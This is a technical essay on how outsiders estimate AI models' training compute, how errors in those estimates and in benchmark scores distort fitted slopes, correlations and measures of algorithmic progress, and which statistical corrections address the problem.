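The table does not include the new total, but it can be calculated from C = 6 × N × D. At 120 tokens per active parameter, D is 120N, so C = 720 × N², or 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP for 650 billion active parameters. At 60 tokens per parameter, C = 360 × N², or 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP for 450 billion parameters, about a quarter of the old figure. The lower token ratio and the lower parameter count each reduce the total by a factor of about two.

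The hardware figures support the same conclusion. At Nesov's usual rate of 10^21 FLOP per H100 per month, 25,000 chips would do 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP in three months. With 50,000 chips, each working twice as fast by using 8-bit numbers, the total would be 3 × 10^26 FLOP in the same time.

The utilisation figure affects the estimate less directly. Nesov had used Anthropic's prices to check the size of the model, since a larger model costs more to run. If utilisation is lower than Nesov had assumed, each parameter costs more to run, so a smaller model can account for the same price. Nesov calculated that a model half the size would need a utilisation of about 0.3 to fit the prices, then compromised by reducing the size estimate by less than half and putting utilisation at about 0.4.

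Nesov chose the assumptions to bring the new figure below 10^26, so its agreement with that limit is not evidence that the assumptions are right. Other combinations would fit equally well. For example, Anthropic could have used 8-bit numbers and a much shorter training run. The limit also does not rule out a true value well below 7.3 × 10^25.

Nesov also cut a forecast for Anthropic's next large model from 6 × 10^27 FLOP to 1.5 × 10^27, although McCandlish's statement concerned only models already released. The cut is sensible if the old assumptions were wrong for Anthropic in general. But a series of estimates now depends on one loosely worded disclosure, and they will all be wrong if Nesov has misread it.

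### Earlier Claude models

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP dates from around mid-2025, so it contains none of the models McCandlish was describing. It includes five earlier Claude models, four of which have estimates between 1.6 × 10^25 and 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, well under McCandlish's limit. Only the estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, is above the limit, and Epoch AI's range for that model goes down to 5 × 10^25. It would be slightly odd if Anthropic had used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP on Opus 4 in 2025 and then less than 10^26 on most of its better models a year later, though improved methods could explain it. McCandlish's statement is therefore weak evidence that the Opus 4 estimate is too high, and almost no evidence about the accuracy of the other four.

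Claude 3.5 Sonnet allows a better check. Epoch AI estimated 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP from the model's test scores. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the model cost "a few $10M's to train". If this means $20 million to $90 million, and an H100 cost $2 an hour, the money would buy 10 to 45 million chip-hours, or about 1.4 × 10^25 to 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP at Nesov's rate. The estimate falls inside this range, which gives mild support to score-based estimates. Epoch AI has otherwise tested these only on models with published weights. However, the range is wide and depends on the assumed hourly price.

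Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a clearer case of overestimation. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the uses of AI, had treated it as a 10^26 FLOP model. Anthropic then told him that it would not count as one and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a correction he added (quoted in Willison 2025, a software developer's blog). Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP can't be tested against these comments because Epoch AI derived it from them.

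The table below puts these cases beside Gopher, the DeepMind model from the first section, for which the developer published a total.

| Model | Outside estimate (FLOP) | What the company disclosed | Estimate ÷ disclosed figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23, from parameters and tokens | 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25, from test scores | A cost equal to roughly 1.4–6.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.6 to 2.6 |
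| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 10^26, Mollick | Not a 10^26 FLOP model | Probably above 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 series | 3 × 10^26, Nesov | Under 10^26 FLOP, if the statement covers it | Above 3 |

Only Gopher has an exact ratio of estimated to disclosed compute. DeepMind also published Gopher's parameter and token counts, so the comparison tests the arithmetic, not outsiders' ability to guess missing inputs. Both clear overestimates are of Anthropic's models, and the company corrected both voluntarily. Companies might be less keen to correct underestimates, so relying on voluntary corrections could make estimates look more biased upward than they are.

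For several other leading models, outside estimates can be compared only with each other. Vladimir_Nesov put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 at about 3 × 10^26 each, or twice that if the companies trained them with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's figures are 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5 and 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3. The GPT-4 estimates are close. Using Nesov's lower figures for the other two models, the Grok-3 estimates differ by a factor of 1.5, and his GPT-4.5 estimate is 4.7 times Epoch AI's. At least one of the two GPT-4.5 estimates must therefore be off by a factor of at least 2.2 (the square root of 4.7).

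### What it would take to test the 90% intervals

To check whether nine in ten of Epoch AI's intervals contain the true value, researchers would need estimates and grades recorded before companies published their figures. They would have to get these from archived copies of the database, because Epoch AI adds official totals to the current version when they appear. They would also have to exclude entries that were copied from official totals in the first place, because those would make the Confident grade look more accurate than it is.

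The company would have to disclose a specific value, because an upper limit can show that an estimate was too high but not that it was too low. Suppose Epoch AI had graded Nesov's old figure of 3 × 10^26 as Likely. The interval would run from 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^27, and a true value just under 10^26 would lie inside it. If the grade had been Confident, the interval would start at 10^26, and the same true value would make the estimate a miss.

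Thirty independent pairs would be enough to catch serious overconfidence, but each grade would need its own thirty. If the intervals are correct, seven or more misses in thirty would occur less than 3% of the time. If the intervals contained the truth only 70% of the time, that many misses would occur about 84% of the time. With ten pairs, even a perfect record would leave it quite plausible that the intervals contain the truth only 80% of the time, because such intervals would produce ten hits in a row about one time in nine.

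These figures assume that the errors are independent, which is doubtful when several models come from the same company. A standard correction for grouped data is:

effective number of pairs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of pairs, m is the number from each developer, and r is the correlation between errors for the same developer's models. With six pairs from each of five developers and a correlation of 0.5, the thirty pairs provide about as much information as nine independent pairs.

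The pairs in the table above fall far short of a calibration test. The nearest thing to one is Epoch AI's trial of its score-based method on models with known compute. Five of the seven estimates were within a factor of three of the true value, and all seven were within a factor of ten. This result doesn't rule out a grade of Confident, because even a method that deserved that grade would miss by more than a factor of three on two or more of seven estimates 15% of the time. The root-mean-square error was 0.36 orders of magnitude, which is between the standard deviations implied by Confident (0.29) and Likely (0.61). Likely seems a fair, perhaps slightly cautious, grade for score-based estimates of models like those tested.

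The seven estimates come from only three developers, however, and Llama 3 405B appears twice. This sample is too limited to show whether Epoch AI's intervals contain the true value 90% of the time.

### Errors shared by one developer's models

Averaging many estimates reduces random error but not an error that they all share. For model i from developer j, this can be written as:

log(estimate) = log(true compute) + b_j + e_ij

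Here b_j is the bias shared by all of developer j's models, and e_ij is the random error for one model. Suppose outsiders overestimate all of one company's models by a factor of three, or 0.48 orders of magnitude, and the random errors have a standard deviation of 0.30. Averaging over twelve models reduces the random error to 0.09, a factor of about 1.2. The average estimate is still about three times too high, but its narrow error bar would make it look precise.

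The seven estimates in Epoch AI's test can't show how common such biases are. On average they were too high by 0.16 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.4, but the standard error of that average is 0.13 even if the errors are independent. When Epoch AI withheld all the Llama 3 models, its estimate was too low for the smallest and too high for the other two, so Meta's models showed no sign of a common bias. The two Qwen estimates were both too high, though one only slightly.

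Differences in efficiency between developers could cause such a bias. According to IT之家, McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it can't see their data. If Anthropic is right, score-based estimates for Claude will tend to be too high, and adding more benchmarks or Claude models won't correct this.

The start-up Magic is an extreme example of these differences. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with published weights, with about one fiftieth of the compute. The comparison uses loss on text that the models had not seen in training, and the gap is 48-fold on private code, 45-fold on research papers and 127-fold on solutions to maths problems. Someone who saw only the losses and assumed that Magic was as efficient as DeepSeek would overestimate Magic's compute by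 those factors. All three are larger than the factor of 31 that Epoch AI allows even for a Speculative estimate. Because the factors differ so much, no single correction would work for every test.

Compute estimates based on a model's scores can also be too low. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked methods the other labs were using. If so, an estimate based on Grok 4's scores would understate its training compute.

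Estimates based on hardware can also share errors. When a company has not said which chips it used, Epoch AI may have to infer them from the institution and the year, and a wrong inference would affect every model the company trained around that time. Guesses based on a company's overall size are even less reliable. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is about 90 times as much on an annual basis. If Anthropic's training runs had grown in proportion from Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3 Opus, they would now take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, some 15 times the limit that most of its 2026 models stayed under. Much of the spending instead goes to serving customers and running experiments.

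Extrapolating from past training runs has a similar weakness. Epoch AI identified Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and projected that there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027. Other developers could still release that many, but most of Anthropic's 2026 releases will not be among them.

One exact figure from a developer would be much more useful than a limit. Researchers could compare it with their estimate for the same model and adjust their estimates for that developer's other models by the same factor. With random errors of 0.30, a correction based on one model would be uncertain by a factor of about two, and one based on four models by a factor of about 1.4. Researchers would have to repeat this comparison as methods improved. Nesov reads Anthropic's loss chart as a sign that Opus 5.5 benefited from new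 pretraining methods that became available during 2026 and were worth about three times as much compute. If that is right, a correction based on a Claude model from the start of 2026 could have been wrong by a factor of three by the end of the year.

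## What errors in compute do to a fitted slope and correlation

Random errors in compute estimates usually make a fitted line flatter and the correlation weaker, even though they move about as many points left as right.

The five invented models from the first section show the effect. Suppose a researcher estimates their compute as follows.

| Model | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error (orders of magnitude) | Index score |
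|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^22 | 10^22 | 0 | 94 |
| B | 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^22 | −0.5 | 122 |
| C | 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^25 | +1.5 | 117 |
| D | 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^23 | −1.5 | 124 |
| E | 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^26 | +0.5 | 143 |

The errors average zero and are uncorrelated with true compute. Using the estimates instead of the true values lowers the fitted slope from 10 to 6.7 and the correlation from 0.90 to 0.74.

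### How random error flattens a line

Statisticians call an error classical when it is independent of the true value, and they call the flattening it causes attenuation. The astronomer Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, gives a derivation that carries over directly to compute. Let x be the logarithm of a model's true compute, e the error, x* the estimate and y the score:

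x* = x + e

y = a + βx + u

Here a is a constant, β is the true slope and u is the model's vertical distance from the true line. The fitted slope is the covariance of x* and y (a measure of how much they rise and fall together) divided by the variance of x* (the square of its standard deviation).

The error has no connection with the score, so the covariance is the same as it would be without error, β × Var(x). But the variance of the estimates is larger than the variance of the true values, because it is Var(x) + Var(e). Dividing one by the other gives:

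fitted slope = β × λ, where λ = Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(e))

The fraction λ is the reliability ratio, the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences in compute between models. Among the five invented models, true compute has a variance of 2 and the errors have a variance of 1, so λ is two thirds and the slope falls from 10 to 6.7. On the chart, the errors spread the dots out horizontally but not vertically. An overestimate puts Model C far to the right, but it still has the score of a smaller model.

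The correlation depends on the reliability of both axes:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(λ_compute × λ_score)

The correlation in the example is 0.90 × √0.667, or 0.74, if the scores are exact, and 0.70 if they have a reliability of 0.9. Errors in the scores lower the correlation but do not flatten the slope, because scores that are too high and too low at any given level of compute average out.

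Collecting more models makes the fitted slope more precise but does not remove the bias. Suppose the true slope is 10, the scatter is seven points, true compute has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and every estimate has an error the size of Epoch AI's Likely grade. The fitted slope will centre on 7.3. With 25 models, its 95% interval runs from about 4.4 to 10.2, which includes the true slope, but with 100 models the interval narrows to about 5.8 to 8.8 and excludes it.

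The flattened, uncorrected line gives the best prediction of a new model's score when that model's compute is estimated in the same way, because the line already allows for the chance that a high estimate is partly error. But it is the wrong line for estimating what a developer would gain from ten times as much compute, or for predicting the score of a model whose compute is known exactly.

### Confidence grades and the spread of compute

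The effect of the errors depends on their size relative to the true spread in compute among the models. The table below uses the error standard deviations that Epoch AI's grades imply (0.29, 0.61 and 0.91) and assumes that the errors are classical. True compute has a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude in the wide sample and 0.4 in the narrow sample, which might be the leading models of a single year.

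| Grade | λ, wide sample | Correlation multiplied by | λ, narrow sample | Correlation multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Likely | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Speculative | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Errors in Confident estimates barely affect a fit across models that span a wide range of compute. Among models close in compute, even these errors reduce the fitted slope by a third, and errors in Speculative estimates reduce it by five sixths.

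If two models' true compute differs by a factor of 2.5 (0.4 orders of magnitude) and both estimates have Likely-sized errors, the estimates will rank the models in the wrong order about 32% of the time. If the true difference is a factor of 100, this will happen about 1% of the time.

A narrow range of compute weakens the correlation even without measurement error, because the differences due to compute shrink while the scatter stays the same. With a slope of 10 and a scatter of seven points, the correlation is 0.82 in the wide sample and 0.50 in the narrow one. Errors of the likely size reduce these to 0.70 and 0.27. A tenfold increase in compute would still add ten points in both samples, but someone who found a correlation of 0.27 among leading models might conclude that compute no longer mattered much.

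The narrow-sample figures apply when the models' true compute values are close together. If an analyst instead takes a wide sample and keeps only the models within a band of *estimated* compute, the correlation falls but the slope stays roughly the same. A model whose true compute is far outside the band can have an estimate inside it, so the true values remain more spread out than the estimates.

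Most datasets contain a mixture of grades, and the average error variance determines λ. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, the worst estimates contribute disproportionately. If 80% of the models are Confident and 20% are Speculative, the Speculative models contribute about 71% of the error variance, and λ in the wide sample is 0.81. Dropping them would raise λ to 0.92 but would probably also remove many of the leading closed models.

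### Guesses built from typical values

The classical error model suits noisy measurements of each AI model's own value, but many compute estimates aren't made that way. When a company hasn't disclosed its chip utilisation, Epoch AI uses a value from comparable models of the same period, so several models may get the same figure while their true values vary around it.

This is called Berkson error, in which the true value equals the estimate plus noise that is independent of the estimate. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* (Wu, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review of environmental health research, gives the example of assigning one monitoring station's air-quality readings to everyone in a study. Under the review's rule for telling the two types apart, error is classical if each individual has their own estimate, especially one that could differ slightly if repeated,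 and Berkson if a group shares one value while the true values differ.

To see what Berkson error does to a slope, write the true value as x = x* + b, where b is the error:

y = a + β(x* + b) + u = a + βx* + (βb + u)

The terms in brackets are unrelated to x*, so they add scatter around the line but leave the fitted slope equal to β on average. The added scatter still lowers the correlation. If true compute has a standard deviation of 1 and the Berkson error has a standard deviation of 0.61, the correlation is multiplied by 0.79.

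Both cases follow from a more general formula, which holds as long as the error is unrelated to u:

fitted slope = β × Cov(x*, x) / Var(x*)

The multiplier equals λ for classical error and 1 for Berkson error. It can also be greater than 1. If an overly cautious estimator pulls every guess toward the middle, so that the estimates differ from one another by half as much as the evidence justifies, the multiplier is 2 and the fitted line is twice as steep as it should be. Machine-learning predictions are often compressed in this way. *Measuring human capital with social media data and machine learning* reports that its estimates of local education levels from Twitter data were too high where education was low and too low where it was high.

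Compute databases almost certainly contain both classical and Berkson error. An estimate that uses a leaked parameter count without adjustment has mostly classical error. If the estimator instead adjusts the count toward what is typical for a model of that date and price, the error is closer to Berkson. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a similar mixture in radon research, where researchers had noisy individual measurements for some people and assigned an area average to those with missing data.

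Epoch AI's grades measure how wide an error is, but not which type it is. The λ values in the table above therefore probably exaggerate the flattening in a typical dataset, particularly for Speculative entries, many of which rest on assumed ranges for the hardware and training time. But some of those ranges come from second-hand reports about one particular model, so it isn't safe to assume that all of the error is Berkson.

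### Estimates that already contain the score

An estimate based on test scores has an error that depends on the score itself, which breaks both models. In the invented data, model B scored 122 with 10^23 FLOP, well above the line. A researcher who didn't know its compute could read it off the line instead:

log₁₀ C = 24 + (122 − 120)/10 = 24.2

This gives 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 16 times the true value and puts model B exactly on the line. If the researcher refits the line with this estimate for B and the true values for the other four models, the slope rises from 10 to 11.7 and the correlation from 0.90 to 0.99, because the one circular estimate removes most of the scatter. If all five estimates were derived from scores this way, the correlation would be exactly 1, whatever the real relationship was.

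Epoch AI is clearly right to advise leaving such estimates out of any fit of scores against compute. Estimating compute from one benchmark and plotting scores from another would not solve the problem, because a model that does unusually well on one benchmark tends to do well on others.

Filtering by estimation method may not catch every case either. Epoch AI raised its compute estimate for Inflection-2.5 by about a fifth, partly because of the model's performance. That change was small, but whenever someone infers that a model must be large because it is very good, the compute estimate partly depends on the score, even if the official method is counting operations.

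### Shared errors and curved relationships

An error shared by every model doesn't change the slope, but an error that affects only one developer's models can raise or lower it. If the two largest invented models, D and E, come from one company and outsiders overestimate the compute of both by a factor of three, the slope falls from 10 to 8.6. If they overestimate the two smallest models instead, it rises to 12.0. The correlation hardly changes in either case (0.89 and 0.93), so it doesn't reveal the error.

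Errors can also pass from one model to many others. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted test scores to compute across 809 language models. They applied the training-token counts for 211 base models to 770 models on a public leaderboard, most of which other people had made by further training those base models. This is sensible, since the original training accounts for nearly all the tokens. But an error in one base model's count is repeated for every model built on it, and there are far fewer independent compute values than models.

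An analyst can remove a company's constant bias from the slope by giving that company its own intercept, as Mertens and colleagues did for ten major developers (they pooled the others into three groups by model size). For those ten, the fit then compares models from the same developer. If outsiders overestimate a company's compute threefold, that company will appear about three times less efficient than it is. The remaining random errors distort this kind of fit more if each company's models span a narrower range of compute than the whole sample.

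Curvature is harder to detect than slope when compute is uncertain. Ting calculates that an error one tenth the size of the true spread flattens a straight line by about 1% but shrinks a squared term by about 4%. The exact loss depends on how the true values are distributed. If true compute and the errors are both normally distributed, the squared term is multiplied by λ², which is 0.53 for Likely estimates in the wide sample. A real slowdown in the returns to compute could therefore look much closer to a straight line than it is.

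Berkson error does flatten the fit when the curve is S-shaped, as it is for a single benchmark. Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 2, where log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. If the compute estimates have Berkson error with a standard deviation of 0.61, an S-curve fitted to them will show a gain of only about 1.6. Converting each score to log-odds before fitting, as Mertens and colleagues did, avoids this because it makes the relationship a straight line.

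Larger errors can severely bias estimates from a curved model. *A generalisation of the method of regression calibration* reports that, in simulations of cancer risk from radiation, ignoring classical errors of 50% often biased the estimated risk by more than 100%. With one standard correction, the estimate was still off by about 60% at the higher dose when the Berkson errors were large.

Error that grows with compute can also make a straight relationship look curved. Developers disclose less about their largest models, so compute estimates may be least accurate at the top of the range, which would flatten the fitted line most there. Mertens and colleagues found a similar flattening when they split 122 models from major developers at the median compute. A tenfold increase in compute went with a gain of 1.10 in log-odds in the lower half and 0.47 in the upper half.

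If error explained the whole difference, λ in the upper half would have to be about 0.43. Mertens and colleagues used an outside website's estimates of parameters and tokens for 16 models, mostly large proprietary ones, and these could matter a good deal among only 61. Their main results were similar when they dropped those 16 from the full sample of 809, but 16 models have little weight in a sample that size, so this is a weak test for the upper half. However, many of the other large models have published weights and token counts, so I doubt that error is the whole explanation. Larger models may gain less on this test from each tenfold increase in compute.

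### When release date is also in the fit

Newer models usually have more compute and better training methods. Analysts who want to separate the two often fit scores to compute and release date together:

score = a + β × (log₁₀ C) + γ × (date in years)

Here β is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute and γ is the yearly gain at fixed compute, which analysts usually attribute to better methods. Error in compute lowers the fitted β, as before, but it also raises the fitted γ. Once the date is in the equation, the fit is in effect comparing models released at the same time. The reliability ratio that matters is therefore:

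λ_date = s² / (s² + σ²)

In this formula s is the standard deviation of true log compute among models of the same date, and σ is the standard deviation of the error. If compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year, the fit gives:

fitted compute slope = λ_date × β

fitted date effect = γ + (1 − λ_date) × β × g

The extra term appears because the date is correlated with a model's true compute. When the compute estimate is noisy, the date provides some of the information about true compute that the estimate lacks, so the fitted effect of the date includes some gains that came from compute.

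Suppose the true slope is 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, and compute grows by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year. Suppose also that true compute at a given date has a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, and that the errors are classical with a standard deviation of 0.61. Then λ_date is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.37), or 0.40, and the fitted compute slope is 4.8, which is 7.2 too low. The fitted date effect is too high by 7.2 × 0.65, or about 4.7 points a year, even if methods have not improved at all.

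The next table adds a true date effect of six points a year. The last column shows the factor increase in compute that a year of better methods is worth, calculated as 10^(date effect / compute slope), with the slope in points per order of magnitude of compute.

| Error in compute | Points per tenfold compute | Points per year | Implied yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 6.0 | 3.2 times |
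| Confident | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.7 times |
| Likely | 4.8 | 10.7 | About 160 times |

The implied efficiency gain grows so quickly because it depends exponentially on the date effect divided by the compute slope, and error in compute raises the date effect while lowering the slope. Published estimates of algorithmic progress that use noisy compute figures can have this bias. The typical model improves by 13.8 points a year in every row, so a forecast that continues both trends would be the same. The error matters for forecasts in which compute stops growing but methods keep improving.

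A slope adjusted for another variable can be far too small even when overall reliability is high. In simulations of blood pressure and kidney function, Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, made blood pressure depend more strongly on age. This raised the overall reliability of the blood-pressure readings to as much as 0.98, but the fitted slope, adjusted for age, was only 0.625 of its true value because the spread of blood pressure among people of the same age had not changed. In the compute example, if release dates have a standard deviation of 1.5 years, the overall reliability is 0.76, nearly twice the 0.40 that applies to the fit.

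The same problem arises in psychology when researchers control for a badly measured variable. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated ice-cream sales and swimming-pool deaths, which both rise on hot days but are otherwise unrelated. When they controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, they still found a significant link in 92% of 10,000 simulations. In their worked example, the link disappeared when they controlled for recorded temperature instead. Such false positives become more common as the sample grows, so a large dataset could show a highly significant date effect that is partly or wholly caused by errors in the compute column.

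Even with exact compute figures, a fit can be biased, because developers choose how much compute to use. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this choice may depend on the quality of a developer's methods, which outsiders can't see. Whitfill simulated the effect on data efficiency using the dataset sizes and release dates of real language models, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The fit gave 16.5% when developers with better methods tended to use more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they tended to use less (a correlation of −0.5). Whitfill's algebra also applies to measurement error, since overestimating compute has the same effect on the fit as unusually poor methods. Classical error therefore acts like the negative correlation and makes progress look too fast.

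Leaving the date out causes a different bias. Ho and colleagues note that a fit of capability to compute across all models will overstate the slope, because methods improved while compute was growing. In the example above, a fit with exact compute but no date would give 19.3 points per tenfold, although the true effect of compute is 12. Likely-sized errors would lower the slope to 14.7, and Speculative-sized errors would lower it to 11.4, which is close to 12 only because the two biases happen to nearly cancel. Correcting the 14.7 for attenuation would return it to 19.3, further from the true effect.

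### Correcting the slope

The simplest correction is to divide the fitted slope by λ. Nobody can observe the variance of true compute directly, so analysts subtract an assumed error variance from the variance of the estimates:

λ = (Var(x*) − σ²) / Var(x*)

Epidemiologists call this regression calibration. If the fit includes other variables, both variances must be those that remain after adjusting for them. Suppose the fitted slope is 6 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1.

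| Assumed error | λ | Corrected slope |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (0.29) | 0.92 | 6.6 |
| Likely (0.61) | 0.63 | 9.6 |
| Speculative (0.91) | 0.17 | 35 |

Every row uses the same data and differs only in the assumed error. If the assumed error is larger than the spread of the estimates, λ becomes negative and the correction fails. Epoch AI's grades are an awkward source for σ because they often overstate the error in compute. For a set of models like MedBERT, whose compute is uncertain by a factor of four but whose grade allows for a factor of ten, using the grade would give 9.6 instead of the correct value of about 7.

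The correction is also wrong if the errors are Berkson. Suppose the true slope is 10, true compute has a standard deviation of 1 and the Berkson errors have a standard deviation of 0.61. The uncorrected slope is then right. But the estimates have a variance of only 0.63, so an analyst who treats the errors as classical will calculate a λ of 0.41 and raise the slope to 24.5.

Deming regression allows for error on both axes when it fits the line. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, gives the formula:

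slope = [S_yy − rS_xx + √((S_yy − rS_xx)² + 4rS_xy²)] / (2S_xy)

S_xx and S_yy are the sums of squared deviations from the mean for the compute estimates and the scores, and S_xy is the sum of the products of those deviations. The ratio r is the variance of the scores around the true line divided by the variance of the compute errors. For the five invented models with their wrong estimates, S_xx is 15, S_yy is 1,234 and S_xy is 100. The two variances are 46.8 and 1, so r is 46.8 and the formula returns the true slope of 10.

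Choosing r is difficult because the vertical variance has to include real differences between models as well as noise in the tests. An analyst who knew only that the test noise was about two points, and therefore set r to 4, would get a slope of 12.1. Benchmark publishers' error bars cover only the noise, so using them alone will make the line too steep.

In simulation-extrapolation, the analyst adds extra random error to the compute estimates, refits the line many times, and records how the average slope falls as the error grows. The analyst then fits a curve to those slopes and extends it back to the point where the total error would be zero. With a true slope of 10 and a λ of two thirds, the slope starts at 6.7 and falls to 5.7, 5.0, 4.4 and 4.0 as the added error variance rises to 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the original. A quadratic fitted to these points reaches only about 9.0 at zero total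 error, because the true curve bends more sharply than a quadratic.

Nab and Groenwold found a similar shortfall when they compared the two methods across many simulated datasets. Even with the correct error variance, simulation-extrapolation had a median bias of −19%, against 0.8% for regression calibration. The 95% intervals from simulation-extrapolation contained the true value only 85% of the time in the median case. Regression calibration therefore seems the better choice for a straight-line fit with classical errors, although it was unreliable when λ was as low as 0.2.

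Correcting a slope also makes it less precise. In Nab and Groenwold's data on pregnant women, regression calibration raised the estimated increase in creatinine (a marker of kidney function) per 10 mmHg of blood pressure from 1.18 to 2.04 units, and widened the 95% interval from 0.14–2.23 to 0.22–4.23.

A Bayesian analysis can handle more of the complications by treating each model's true compute as unknown and estimating it together with the slope. It can fix a model's compute at an exactly disclosed value, exclude values above an upper limit like Anthropic's, and give every other model its own error width. It can also include a term for errors common to one developer. Wu and colleagues recommend Bayesian or simulation-based likelihood methods when shared errors are large, because the simpler corrections are suited to errors that are independent between individuals.

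Such a model still depends on the analyst's assumptions about the size and type of the errors, the spread of true compute and the shape of the relationship. The analyst usually can't tell from the scores and estimates alone how much of the scatter is error and how much is real. Ting tested a related method that finds the best-fitting true values for a neural network's inputs. It worked best when the errors were less than about half the spread of the true values. Likely estimates meet that condition only if true compute has a standard deviation of more than about 1.2 orders of magnitude, which a sample of leading models will not have.

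The adjusted compute values from these methods also depend on the scores. In the five-model example, the best estimate of each model's true compute is a weighted average, with 32% of the weight on the original estimate and 68% on the value implied by the model's score. Plotting the adjusted values against the same scores would bring back the circularity.

Without disclosed totals to measure the errors against, the most useful approach is probably to repeat the correction over a range of plausible error variances, as Nab and Groenwold suggest. In their blood-pressure example, variances from 37 to 59 gave corrected effects from 1.75 to 2.38, all well above the uncorrected 1.18. For compute, the range should include the possibility that much of the error is Berkson error, which needs no correction.

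## Errors in test scores: sampling, test conditions and contamination

Test scores are easier to find than compute figures, but they contain errors too. GPQA Diamond, a popular test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, has only 198 questions. For a model that scores 50%, the standard error is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 198) = 0.036

The standard error is about 3.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval around a score of 50% runs from about 43% to 57%. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points (the next section gives the source for this slope). Seven points then correspond to 0.58 orders of magnitude of compute. Someone who estimated the model's compute from this one score would be uncertain by a factor of about 3.8 either way, even if the fitted line were exactly right. The 90% interval would be a factor of 3.1 either way, about the same as for Epoch AI's Confident grade.

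Longer tests have less sampling error, but halving the error takes four times as many questions. Comparisons between two models can be more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. On a 198-question test, if two scores near 50% were independent, the standard error of their difference would be 5.0 points. If each model instead got 15 questions right that the other got wrong, and their results matched on the rest, the standard error would be 2.8 points.

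### When score errors change the slope

Let x be the logarithm of a model's compute, y its true score and v the error in the score. The fitted slope is:

Cov(x, y + v) / Var(x) = β + Cov(x, v) / Var(x)

Here β is the true slope. Luck in answering questions is unrelated to compute, so the last term is zero on average and the estimated slope is unbiased.

Random score error widens the scatter. If real differences between models already scatter the scores by seven points, a sampling error of 3.6 points raises the scatter to √(7² + 3.6²), or 7.9 points. This lowers the correlation, as the formula in the previous section implies, and an analyst needs about a quarter more models to estimate the slope with the same precision.

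The last term in the formula matters when the error rises or falls with compute. An error that grows by two points with each tenfold increase in compute adds two points to the slope, and adding more models to the fit does not remove it. Test conditions and contamination can cause errors of this kind.

### Accuracy on one test and on questions like it

The standard error above treats the 198 questions as a sample from a much larger set. Whether that is appropriate depends on what the score is meant to measure. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NIST AI 800-3, a report on statistical models for AI testing. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider class of similar questions).

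A model's results vary for two reasons. Some questions are harder for it than others, and it may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Let B be the variance between questions in the chance of a correct answer, W the average variance between attempts at the same question, n the number of questions and k the number of attempts at each. Then:

variance of benchmark accuracy = W / (n × k)

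variance of generalized accuracy = B / n + W / (n × k)

For a model that scores 50%, B and W add up to 0.25. The table below assumes B is 0.15 and W is 0.10.

| Attempts per question | Standard error, these 198 questions | Standard error, wider class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 10 | 0.7 points | 2.8 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.8 points |

Repeated runs of the test quickly make the estimate of benchmark accuracy very precise, but uncertainty about accuracy on the wider class of questions (generalized accuracy) stays above 2.7 points unless more questions are added. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed test without differing significantly in generalized accuracy, as NIST points out. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy.

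The balance between B and W varies from test to test. NIST researchers found that a group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks, one of word problems about small tables and the other of logical arguments to check. The models were more consistent on each table problem, but their performance varied more across table problems. Repeated attempts would therefore improve the precision of the logic scores more than that of the table scores.

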